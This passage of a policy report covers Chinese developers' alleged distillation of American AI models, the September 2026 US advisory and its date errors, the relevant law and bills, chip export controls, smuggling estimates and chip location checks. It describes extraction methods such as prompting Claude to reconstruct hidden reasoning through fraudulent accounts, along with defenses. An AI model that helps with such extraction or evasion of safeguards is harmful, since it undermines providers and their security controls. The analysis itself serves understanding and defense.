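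A clear link to a state does not guarantee a conviction either. In July 2026 the Justice Department dropped a 15-year-old economic espionage case against Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned company, and gave up the right to bring the charges again, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* (2026).

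## Chinese companies' distillation of American models

Linwei Ding copied Google's files, but a company can distill an American model just by paying to use it, saving its answers and training its own model on them. American companies and officials accuse six leading Chinese developers of doing this on an enormous scale, using accounts that hide their identities. There is good evidence that this happens, but much less evidence for the US government's claim that distillation is the core of how these companies build their models.

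### What a customer can copy

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee in April that major AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper ones, as Google does with its Gemini Flash series. A model's owner has an advantage over outsiders in distilling it. Before a model outputs a word, it assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, and the owner can train a small model to match all of those probabilities, while a customer sees only the word that was selected.

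Customers learn much more if they can also see how the model reasoned. Many recent models write out their working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Take a competition problem whose answer is 204. A student model trained on the answer alone has one number to copy and must find the method itself. If it also gets a trace of 3,000 words, it has 3,000 words to learn from, including the places where the teacher model noticed a mistake and went back. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce its total error:

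error = −[log p(word 1) + log p(word 2) + … + log p(last word)]

Here p is the probability the student assigned to the word the teacher produced. The answer alone adds one term to this sum, while the trace adds thousands. The developer can also discard every trace that ends in a wrong answer.

DeepSeek measured the benefit of distillation using its own reasoning model, R1, which it was free to copy. For a 2025 paper, its researchers trained a smaller model from Alibaba on about 800,000 examples they had prepared with R1. The smaller model then solved 72.6 percent of the problems in a difficult American mathematics exam, compared with 47 percent when it learned by trial and error instead of from R1's examples.

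OpenAI has hidden its models' full reasoning since it released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and gave competition as one of its reasons. Hiding the reasoning does not completely prevent distillation. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek asked Anthropic's Claude models to imagine and write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. The steps Claude writes may not be the ones it used to reach the answer, but another model can still learn from them if they are sound.

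DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme. A model that practises on graded tasks can sometimes surpass the model it learns from, which it cannot do by copying alone.

Distillation mostly teaches a model how to use knowledge it already has. It doesn't supply the original model's weights, architecture or training method, and it doesn't replace pre-training. The largest campaign Anthropic has reported involved 28.8 million exchanges. If each averaged 1,000 tokens, that would be 28.8 billion tokens, while DeepSeek pre-trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion, about 500 times as many. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), a Berkeley paper, found that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers impressed human raters but improved little on tasks the answers did not cover. DeepSeek's researchers concluded that going beyond the best existing models may still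 require stronger base models and more trial-and-error training.

### What the American companies reported

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June Anthropic told two senators that operators linked to Qwen, Alibaba's AI lab, had generated another 28.8 million through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*.

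The Alibaba figures work out to an average of 640,000 exchanges a day in total but only about 26 a day per account, no more than a busy programmer might send. Anthropic therefore looks for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, synchronised timing, and tens of thousands of similar prompts aimed at one skill. It traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

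OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation in a memo to Congress on 12 February, without quantifying it. On the same day, Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts meant to make Gemini reveal its reasoning. Google did not name those responsible.

Anthropic's numbers are the most detailed, but outsiders cannot check them. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the Washington think tank SCSP, adds them up to at least 44.8 million exchanges and warns that they are a provider's allegations. Anthropic also competes with the Chinese developers it accuses and has long supported export controls, which it argues distillation undermines.

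The counts may also include ordinary use. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so a Chinese programmer who just wants help with code also has to go through a reseller. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with other customers' requests. Anthropic saw MiniMax move nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. That fits a distillation campaign, but a team using Claude to write software might switch just as quickly.

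Even so, tens of thousands of near-identical prompts from hundreds of coordinated accounts are hard to explain as ordinary use. The main uncertainty is how much of the traffic was used for training.

Distillation is also much cheaper than developing a leading system from scratch, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars. In 2025 Anthropic charged $15 per million output tokens for its mid-priced Sonnet models. At that price, the answers in the Alibaba campaign would cost about $430,000 if they averaged 1,000 tokens, or $4.3 million if they averaged 10,000.

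### The September advisory

In April, the White House accused mostly China-based groups of "industrial-scale" distillation (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). In July, it accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3 (Johnson, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA made a much broader accusation in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026).

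| Company | Period in the advisory | American models used | Chinese models improved | Exchanges with Claude, by Anthropic's count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | 12 entries: Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok | R1, V3 | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | Since at least mid-2025 | 18 entries: Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok | Kimi K2, Kimi K3 | Over 3.4 million |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude and GPT-5 | Qwen | Over 28.8 million |
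| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude and Gemini | M2 | Over 13 million |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude and the GPT-5 series | Step 4 | None published |
| Z.ai | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus | Not stated | None published |

Anthropic's counts come from its own disclosures and do not always cover the same period as the advisory. For example, the campaign Anthropic attributed to operators linked to Alibaba took place in spring 2026.

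The agencies describe a grey market of resellers known as "transfer stations". A transfer station passes a customer's request to an American model and returns the answer, so the American company cannot see who is asking. SCSP points out that using a transfer station does not prove that a customer is distilling the model.

The agencies wrote that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". This is a modest claim, since OpenAI had publicly accused DeepSeek of distillation in January 2025 and it would be strange if Beijing were unaware. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* describes the practice as tacitly encouraged but not directed by China's leaders. The Chinese government documents that Reuters reviewed encourage distillation in general but do not instruct companies to distil American models, according to AsiaOne's *China taps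 US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

The agencies recommend that American companies detect suspicious accounts and prompts, subtly change the answers they give to suspected distillers, and share what they find with one another and with cloud providers.

Changing the answers sent to suspected distillers is the riskiest defense, because innocent customers may get worse answers without knowing it. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to a distiller, and a detector catches 90 percent of distillers but wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. Only about 8 percent of the flagged accounts would belong to distillers. A company would need a far more accurate detector, or strong evidence from several accounts, before it could safely change answers.

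Sharing information about distillers matters because they can switch to another company's models when one blocks them. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Moonshot switched to Google and Meta models after OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out. Anthropic had made Claude harder to distil in October. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), one change stops users from editing a conversation's history, which makes Claude's reasoning harder to extract.

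### Dates that do not fit

The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but several of those models did not exist at the time.

| Date | American model on the list | DeepSeek release |
|---|---|---|
| 26 December 2024 | | V3 |
| 20 January 2025 | | R1 |
| 24 February 2025 | Claude 3.7 | |
| 22 May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | |
| 28 May 2025 | | Updated R1 |
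| 9 July 2025 | Grok 4 | |
| 5 August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | |
| 21 August 2025 | | V3.1 |
| 29 September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | V3.2-Exp |
| 1 December 2025 | | V3.2 |

Of the models on the list, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and possibly "GPT-4 Mini" (a name OpenAI never used for a model) were available to customers when R1 came out. The others cannot have contributed to the original R1 or V3.

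DeepSeek could have used Claude 3.7 for the updated R1 in May, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for V3.2 in December, which would explain part of the list. But the agencies' dates still do not fit, because GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all came out after mid-2025. Most likely, either the campaign lasted longer than the agencies wrote, or the agencies combined evidence from different periods.

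The agencies' claim about MiniMax has a similar problem. They list Gemini 3 Pro among the models MiniMax used to improve M2, but M2 came out in October 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro in November. A later version of M2 could again explain the mismatch. The list for Moonshot includes the same Google image model twice, once under its nickname, Nano Banana. It also includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI lets anyone build on.

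These mistakes are a reason not to rely on the advisory for details, but they don't mean the campaigns never happened. The agencies also did not explain how they linked the requests to each company. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, complains that the advisory contains no evidence. The complaint is fair, although Anthropic had already described some of its own evidence in February.

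The advisory also criticises DeepSeek's often-quoted training cost of $5.6 million for leaving out the true cost of distilled data. Anthropic counted 150,000 exchanges with DeepSeek. If each answer was 10,000 tokens long, they would have cost only about $22,500 in total at the Sonnet price. The omission is large only if the true cost includes what American companies spent on making the models.

### How large the American lead is

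The size of the American lead depends heavily on the task. In July's tests, Kimi K3 beat the best American models at front-end coding but fell far behind the leading models at hacking. Kimi K3 scores 158 on Epoch AI's index of overall ability and Fable 5 scores 163, according to SCSP.

The best American model scored about 142 points in January 2025, according to SCSP, and 163 by mid-2026, a gain of about 1.2 points a month. At that rate, Kimi K3's five-point deficit is roughly four months. CAISI estimated in April that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind, but the two estimates use different tests and different Chinese models, so they do not show that the gap halved.

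These tests only cover models that someone outside the company could use. American companies have held back some of their strongest models, so their real lead could be larger.

In the week ending 6 September, four of the five most-used models on OpenRouter were Chinese, according to Chen and Li. OpenRouter's customers choose among many models and can switch easily, so cheap models probably have a larger share there than in the market as a whole.

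### How much distillation explains

The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed and described it as one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. AsiaOne reported both views in November, and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) agreed with the official that month.

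Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, which leave little doubt that distillation of American models is common. In 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and used them to make 10,750 training examples in two languages for an Alibaba model. Alibaba's own researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material for smaller Qwen models. They published this work, which suggests they did not regard it as theft. But most of these projects aimed to improve small models, so they provide little evidence of how much distillation contributed to the best Chinese models.

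The timing fits poorly with the official's view. On SCSP's reading of Epoch AI's index, the gap between American and Chinese models shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about three in January 2025, when R1 came out, then widened to about nine by November 2025. China came closest just after the campaigns in the advisory began, and fell back during the year when several of them were under way. American models may have improved faster that year, and China might have fallen further behind without distillation. But China's large gains before 2025 either had another cause or came from distillation for which nobody has published evidence.

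DeepSeek has denied the most serious accusation, that R1 learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. Its researchers told this to reviewers of the R1 paper, which Nature published in September 2025. They acknowledged that R1's base model had learned from web pages, some of which contained text written by other AI models. The denial is only the company's word, but other developers have also had success with R1's main training method, which rewards correct answers.

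The crackdown of autumn 2026 is the closest thing to an experiment on how much Chinese companies depend on distillation. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November. It missed that date partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation, according to a person quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but new limits on its use of chips abroad could delay the model into 2027. Losing some access to American models' answers therefore seems to have delayed Z.ai by about a month so far, and losing computing power may delay it longer. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing power.

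These reports come from anonymous sources early in the crackdown. They suggest that distillation does help Chinese developers but that chips matter more. Mertens and colleagues similarly found that compute explained most of the performance of the best models.

Chinese models' results in different fields are also consistent with distillation playing a limited role. They do well at front-end coding, where American models will answer almost any request, and badly at hacking, where American companies restrict access or filter answers, leaving distillers less to copy. But Chinese companies may also have put less effort into hacking, and copying alone can't explain how Kimi K3 beat the American models at front-end coding.

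SCSP says that benchmark scores cannot separate China's own progress from gains through distillation, and it acknowledges that Chinese engineering has made real advances. On the public evidence, distillation probably saves Chinese companies time and money in post-training, but the claim that it is the core of their work remains unproven.

### Beijing's reply

China's commerce ministry called the advisory groundless on 9 September. It described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. The Chinese embassy had called the White House's claim in April "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*.

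The ministry's charge of double standards is partly right. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes how American companies build on Chinese models, and writers, artists and publishers are suing American developers for training on their work without permission. But Chinese developers of open-weight models invite others to build on them, whereas Anthropic forbids customers to train competing models without its permission and does not sell to China at all. The use of false accounts is also harder to defend than the distillation itself.

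### Why the law barely covers it

A distiller sends questions to a service designed to answer them, without breaking in or taking the model's weights. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that people who are allowed to obtain information from a computer do not break the main federal hacking law just by obtaining it for an improper purpose. A banned company that comes back under a false name is in a weaker legal position. In 2016 an appeals court ruled against a company that had kept using Facebook after Facebook told it to stop and tried to block it.

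Breaking the terms of service is a breach of contract, not in itself a crime. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) points out that these terms differ between providers, change often and forbid some things that pose little security risk. An American company could sue for damages, but it would have trouble collecting them from a company in China.

Copyright gives American AI companies little protection against distillation. American law protects only work with a human author, so a model's answers are probably not covered. Even if they were, OpenAI's terms give customers any rights in the answers they receive.

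Trade secret law, which prosecutors used against Ding, is more promising for the American companies. It allows people to study a product to learn how it works, but not to obtain secrets by misrepresentation. An answer that any customer can buy hardly counts as a secret, though a hidden reasoning trace might.

A useful precedent is *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), in which a rival used software to collect millions of insurance quotes from a public website. Anyone could look up a single quote, but the appeals court held that taking enough of them could still amount to stealing the database behind them. A lawyer for Anthropic could argue that millions of answers likewise reveal the model behind them. A distiller would reply that a student model is a new product and that no quantity of answers reproduces the original.

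### Talks, bills and sanctions

US Commerce Department officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July and warned that some of it could amount to intellectual property theft. The Chinese side defended the technique but said it was open to acting against actual theft. According to AsiaOne, it made no concrete commitments.

In April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. FDD Action's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), a summary by a group that supports the bill, describes how it would work. The secretary of state would publish a list of foreign organisations that extract the abilities of closed American models. Those on the list could face sanctions that freeze their assets. They could also be added to the Commerce Department's Entity List, which requires suppliers to get a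 licence before selling them American technology.

The Center for Data Innovation supports the idea but objects that the bill's definition of extraction is too broad because it relies heavily on breaches of terms of service. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the think tank IAPS, argues that Congress should also clarify how distillation relates to trade secret theft. The 2022 law behind the sanctions on Ding's company applies only to trade secrets, so to use it against a distiller, the government would first have to argue that the distiller had stolen one.

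The Senate has its own bill, the BLADE Act, which two Republicans and two Democrats introduced on 5 August (Office of Senator Bill Hagerty, *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act*, 2026). Other proposals would strengthen defences. In July two senators introduced a bill to help AI companies work together against espionage and distillation (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies*, 2026). An October bill would have the government publish guidance on stopping distillation (Johnson, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, 2026).

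Zhou reported that by mid-October the United States had not put any Chinese company on the Entity List for distillation. Z.ai had been on the list since January 2025 for other reasons and still became one of China's leading developers. Freezing assets would be a much heavier penalty, especially for Alibaba, which does business around the world and has shares listed in New York. It would also give Beijing a strong reason to carry out its threat of countermeasures.

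## Chip export controls and chip smuggling

Chips are easier to keep from a rival than any other input to frontier AI, because they can't be downloaded. The American company Nvidia designs most of the best AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them with machines from a few suppliers in the Netherlands, Japan and the United States. Since October 2022 the US government has used these bottlenecks to limit China's computing power. The controls have held China back, but smuggled chips may have provided about a third of its AI computing power at the end of 2025.

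### What the controls cover

The first broad controls covered advanced chips and the equipment for making them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports for the US Commerce Department, revised them a year later (BIS, 2023). The controls had to cover both chips and equipment because otherwise China could have kept buying chips or made its own. They also apply to chips made abroad with American technology, so China can't buy them from TSMC instead.

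BIS measures a chip mainly by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

Nvidia's H100 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,800. The 2022 US export rule restricted chips that had a TPP of at least 4,800 and also exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, an H100 with slower links, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of them. In October 2023 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed the condition on link speed, so the restrictions then covered the H800. Nvidia then designed the much slower H20.

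| Chip | Approximate TPP | Status for buyers in China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | Restricted in 2022 |
| H800 | 15,800 | Allowed until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,400 | Allowed until April 2025, then again from July 2025 |
| H200 | 15,800 | Licences considered case by case since January 2026 |
| B200 | 36,000 | Licences normally refused |

### Reversals in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 the Commerce Department began requiring a licence for the H20, which stopped sales. It relented in July, but China then restricted imports of the chip.

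In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the far stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the US government, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. The rule covers chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and limited memory speed. An American laboratory must test each shipment, and the seller must show that American customers won't wait longer for their orders.

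A seller also can't ship more than half as many units of any one product to China as it ships to American customers. That limit is generous. If Nvidia shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could ask to sell 500,000 to China, roughly as much computing power as smugglers are thought to have brought into the country in all of 2025.

The policy on renting chips moved in the opposite direction. BIS concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that selling remote use of a computer was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company could therefore lawfully rent chips in Malaysia that it could not buy. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that an American agency was mapping this trade in August 2026, after the release of Kimi K3 drew attention to it. A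 new rule took effect on 19 November.

### The rules in December 2026

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the main changes, which leave the January policy on the H200 alone. Together, the rules require a licence for sales of advanced AI chips to:

- Buyers in China. BIS considers applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case and normally refuses anything faster.
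- Companies with Chinese headquarters or parents, wherever they are. BIS normally refuses these even for an H200, so a Chinese company has a better chance of getting one delivered to Shanghai than to Kuala Lumpur.
- Buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk of smuggling. American companies operating there are exempt but their suppliers must report the sales.
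- Data centres anywhere outside the United States that the seller knows will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP of computing power.

The last limit is low, at about 760 H100s or 330 B200s, while the chips that DeepSeek used for V3 have a total processing performance of 32 million. Data centres that already exceed the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or stop. But *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, points out that Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

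The November rule also formally ended most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration had never enforced. The Diffusion Rule would have created a worldwide licensing system for chips and controlled the export of some model weights. Its repeal removes the export control category for weights.

### How chips reach China

Smugglers usually buy servers in the name of a company outside China, then ship them to China. In a case brought in March 2026, the Department of Justice alleges that three people used Thai companies as the supposed buyers of servers bound for China. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* puts the value of the scheme at $170 million.

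Many shipments are much smaller. C4ADS (2026), a research group that studies illicit networks, found 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips, hidden inside larger contracts.

Selling export-controlled chips isn't illegal in China, so brokers there can advertise. In 2024, journalists counted more than 70 sellers. The trade has to stay secret only outside China, where servers leave the lawful supply chain.

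Companies can use export-controlled chips without importing them by renting computing power in a foreign data centre. In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Fortune (2025). They planned to train models there on Nvidia chips and take the models home. This was probably lawful, provided the data centre had obtained its chips properly.

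### The Super Micro case

The largest prosecution concerns servers from Super Micro, a California company that builds machines around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 prosecutors charged its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, a sales manager named Ruei-Tsang Chang and a contractor named Ting-Wei Sun with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers. They did not charge the company.

Prosecutors allege that the men sold the servers to a company in Southeast Asia that had no room to store or use so many, and that brokers moved most of them to China. In December 2025 a Commerce Department officer came to inspect servers that were supposedly in storage. According to the indictment, those servers were already in China, and Sun had helped set up dummies in their place.

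Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026 (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Chang was a fugitive when the Department of Justice announced the case (*Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*).

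The plea is good evidence that the scheme existed, but it doesn't establish how large it was. The only specific amount that prosecutors have claimed reached China is $510 million worth of servers, all in April and May 2025.

### Estimates of smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate uses H100-equivalents because a newer chip can do the work of several older ones.

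Epoch AI made two estimates and blended them. The first starts from court cases and press investigations, which allege the diversion of about 282,000 H100-equivalents. In simplified form:

smuggled = alleged × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

If half of the alleged chips reached China and investigators detect a quarter of all smuggling, the total is 564,000 smuggled chips. The total rises to 1.4 million if they detect 10 percent and falls to 176,000 if they detect 80 percent. Epoch AI's central guess of a quarter draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may have little in common with chip smuggling.

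The allegations are also concentrated in two cases, Super Micro (about 141,000 H100-equivalents) and the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed (111,000). Bloomberg found that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had counted only about 86,000 at its sites. Nobody has proved that the missing chips went to China, and Epoch AI considers it possible that none did. In November, House Democrats asked for records on how officials had handled the investigation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

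The second estimate multiplies the number of Chinese sellers by the number of chips each might sell in a year, from about 200 to 12,000. Its median is 700,000 chips, compared with 530,000 for the first.

| Period | Source | Chips | H100-equivalents | 90% range, H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS | 136,000 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| 2024 | Epoch AI | 169,000 | 159,000 | 64,000–419,000 |
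| To end of 2025 | ChinaTalk | 378,000 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| To end of 2025 | Epoch AI | 466,000 | 663,000 | 294,000–1.6 million |

These estimates are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. ChinaTalk based its estimate on the one from CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, and Epoch AI took part of its method from CNAS.

Trade statistics provide a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Some of this gap reflects different recording methods rather than smuggling, because China records where goods were made and other countries record where they send them. But Nanos and colleagues found that the servers arriving from Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000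 each on average, which is typical of AI servers and far more than ordinary servers cost. They put the value visible in public trade data at about $11 billion or more in 2026.

They also state that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At about 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including cooling, that would be roughly a million H100s. Much of the data behind the figure is private, and SemiAnalysis sells such data.

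Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". On 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", according to ChinaTechNews' *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026).

### What share of China's computing power is smuggled

Epoch AI's figures imply that by the end of 2025 China had lawfully imported or made chips equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s. This total excludes smuggled chips.

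| Estimate | Smuggled | China's total | Smuggled share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 290,000 | 1.5 million | 19% |
| Median | 660,000 | 1.9 million | 35% |
| High | 1.6 million | 2.8 million | 57% |

In 2024, smuggling probably supplied China with more AI computing power than Huawei, the country's leading designer of AI chips, did. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips that year, while China legally imported about a million Nvidia chips, according to Epoch AI. An Ascend 910B has about a third of the processing speed of an Nvidia H100, so Huawei's output was equivalent to roughly 65,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips were equivalent to 159,000 H100s. These comparisons are rough because they ignore memory and software, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* warns.

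Prices help explain the smuggling. Before the ban, China bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s, or about 220,000 H100-equivalents at roughly $82,000 each. The Super Micro servers cost about $18,000 per H100-equivalent. Even at twice the normal price, which some smugglers charge, they cost less than half as much as the legal H20s. This comparison understates the H20's value for running finished models, where its fast memory matters more, but for training new models the smuggled chips were much cheaper.

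### The theft of TSMC's secrets

A country that can't buy enough chips might try to steal the knowledge needed to make them. TSMC's 2-nanometre process, its most advanced, would be an obvious target, but the best-known theft case involving it has no public link to China.

In August 2025 Taiwanese prosecutors charged a former TSMC engineer and two of his former colleagues. He had joined the Taiwanese subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese maker of chipmaking equipment. Prosecutors alleged that he got the other two, who still worked at TSMC, to share details of its 2-nanometre process so that Tokyo Electron could improve its etching machines and win more orders from TSMC. They sought prison sentences of 14, nine and seven years, partly under a national security law that protects Taiwan's most important technologies.

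In December 2025 Taiwanese prosecutors also charged Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary with not doing enough to prevent the theft, and sought a fine of NT$120 million (about $3.8 million). Tokyo Electron had dismissed the employee and said it had found no evidence that the information had reached anyone outside the company.

The alleged beneficiary was a supplier, from a friendly country, that wanted to sell TSMC more machines. China would have had trouble using the secrets, because a 2-nanometre factory needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and it has never been allowed to sell them to China.

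### Whether the controls work

Supporters of the controls can cite what Chinese developers have said. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Z.ai and Moonshot both expected delays in 2026 if they lost computing power abroad. The November rule is already having an effect abroad. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since then, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

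Even with smuggling, China is far behind in computing power. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents is about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power. That implies a world total of about 22 million, of which China had between 8 and 9 percent. BISI cites an estimate that the United States would have 21 to 49 times China's AI computing capacity if it exported no chips there.

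Having fewer chips would also limit what China could do with a stolen model. If China used all its chips to run one, blocking all smuggling would cut the number of copies it could run by about a third, based on Epoch AI's median estimate. That would be a large loss if the government wanted to use the model across its economy, but it would matter much less if it wanted a few thousand copies to look for flaws in American software.

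Critics argue that the controls reduce American companies' sales and push China to build its own industry. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge after the H20 ban, mostly for stock it could no longer sell, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October 2025 that the company's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 percent to zero. By then, however, Washington was allowing H20 sales again and Beijing was discouraging them.

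Beijing's refusal of the H20s is the best evidence for the critics' other claim. A government that only wanted computing power would have accepted them, so China seems willing to give up some AI progress now to create demand for Chinese chips. The controls gave it a strong reason to do so, though its chip subsidies began years before 2022. The refusal also means that lifting the controls might not bring back the lost sales.

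It is harder to show that the controls have made Chinese chipmaking better than it would otherwise have been. Huawei has more eager customers, but the controls also deny its suppliers the best machines and, since December 2024, advanced memory chips. Smuggling also weakens the critics' argument, because a developer that can get smuggled B200s has less need for Huawei's chips. On the evidence so far, the controls have clearly reduced the computing power available to Chinese developers during the 2020s. It is still unclear whether they will also leave China with a stronger chip industry in the 2030s.

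### Location checks

Inspectors have to visit a data centre to count its chips, and the Super Micro case suggests that even then they can get the count wrong. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the Senate in May 2025, proposed making exported AI chips able to verify their location.

The usual design relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so:

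greatest possible distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A buyer might claim to keep its chips in Johor, just across the border from Singapore. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away. It can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. Dummy servers would fail the check because they don't have the chips' keys.

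A slow response proves little, since networks are often congested, and a chip disconnected from the internet won't respond at all. But if thousands of chips in a data centre stopped responding, it would be worth sending an inspector there. A smuggler could evade the system by extracting a chip's key, but doing this for thousands of chips would be difficult.

China has treated location tracking in chips as a threat. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after the US allowed H20 sales again, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip contained "backdoors", citing American calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or remote off switches and argued that adding them would create a weakness that hackers could exploit. A location check that only measures distance doesn't need an off switch, but a Chinese buyer can't easily confirm that a chip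 contains nothing else. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had developed optional software that lets data centre operators check where their chips are, though smugglers would presumably not install it.

Location checks would be most useful outside China, on chips that are supposed to stay in places like Malaysia, where Beijing's objections matter less. Their main drawback would be fewer lawful sales to China, because building checks into every chip would give Beijing another reason to tell Chinese companies to buy from Huawei.

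## China's state support for AI and its own protective measures

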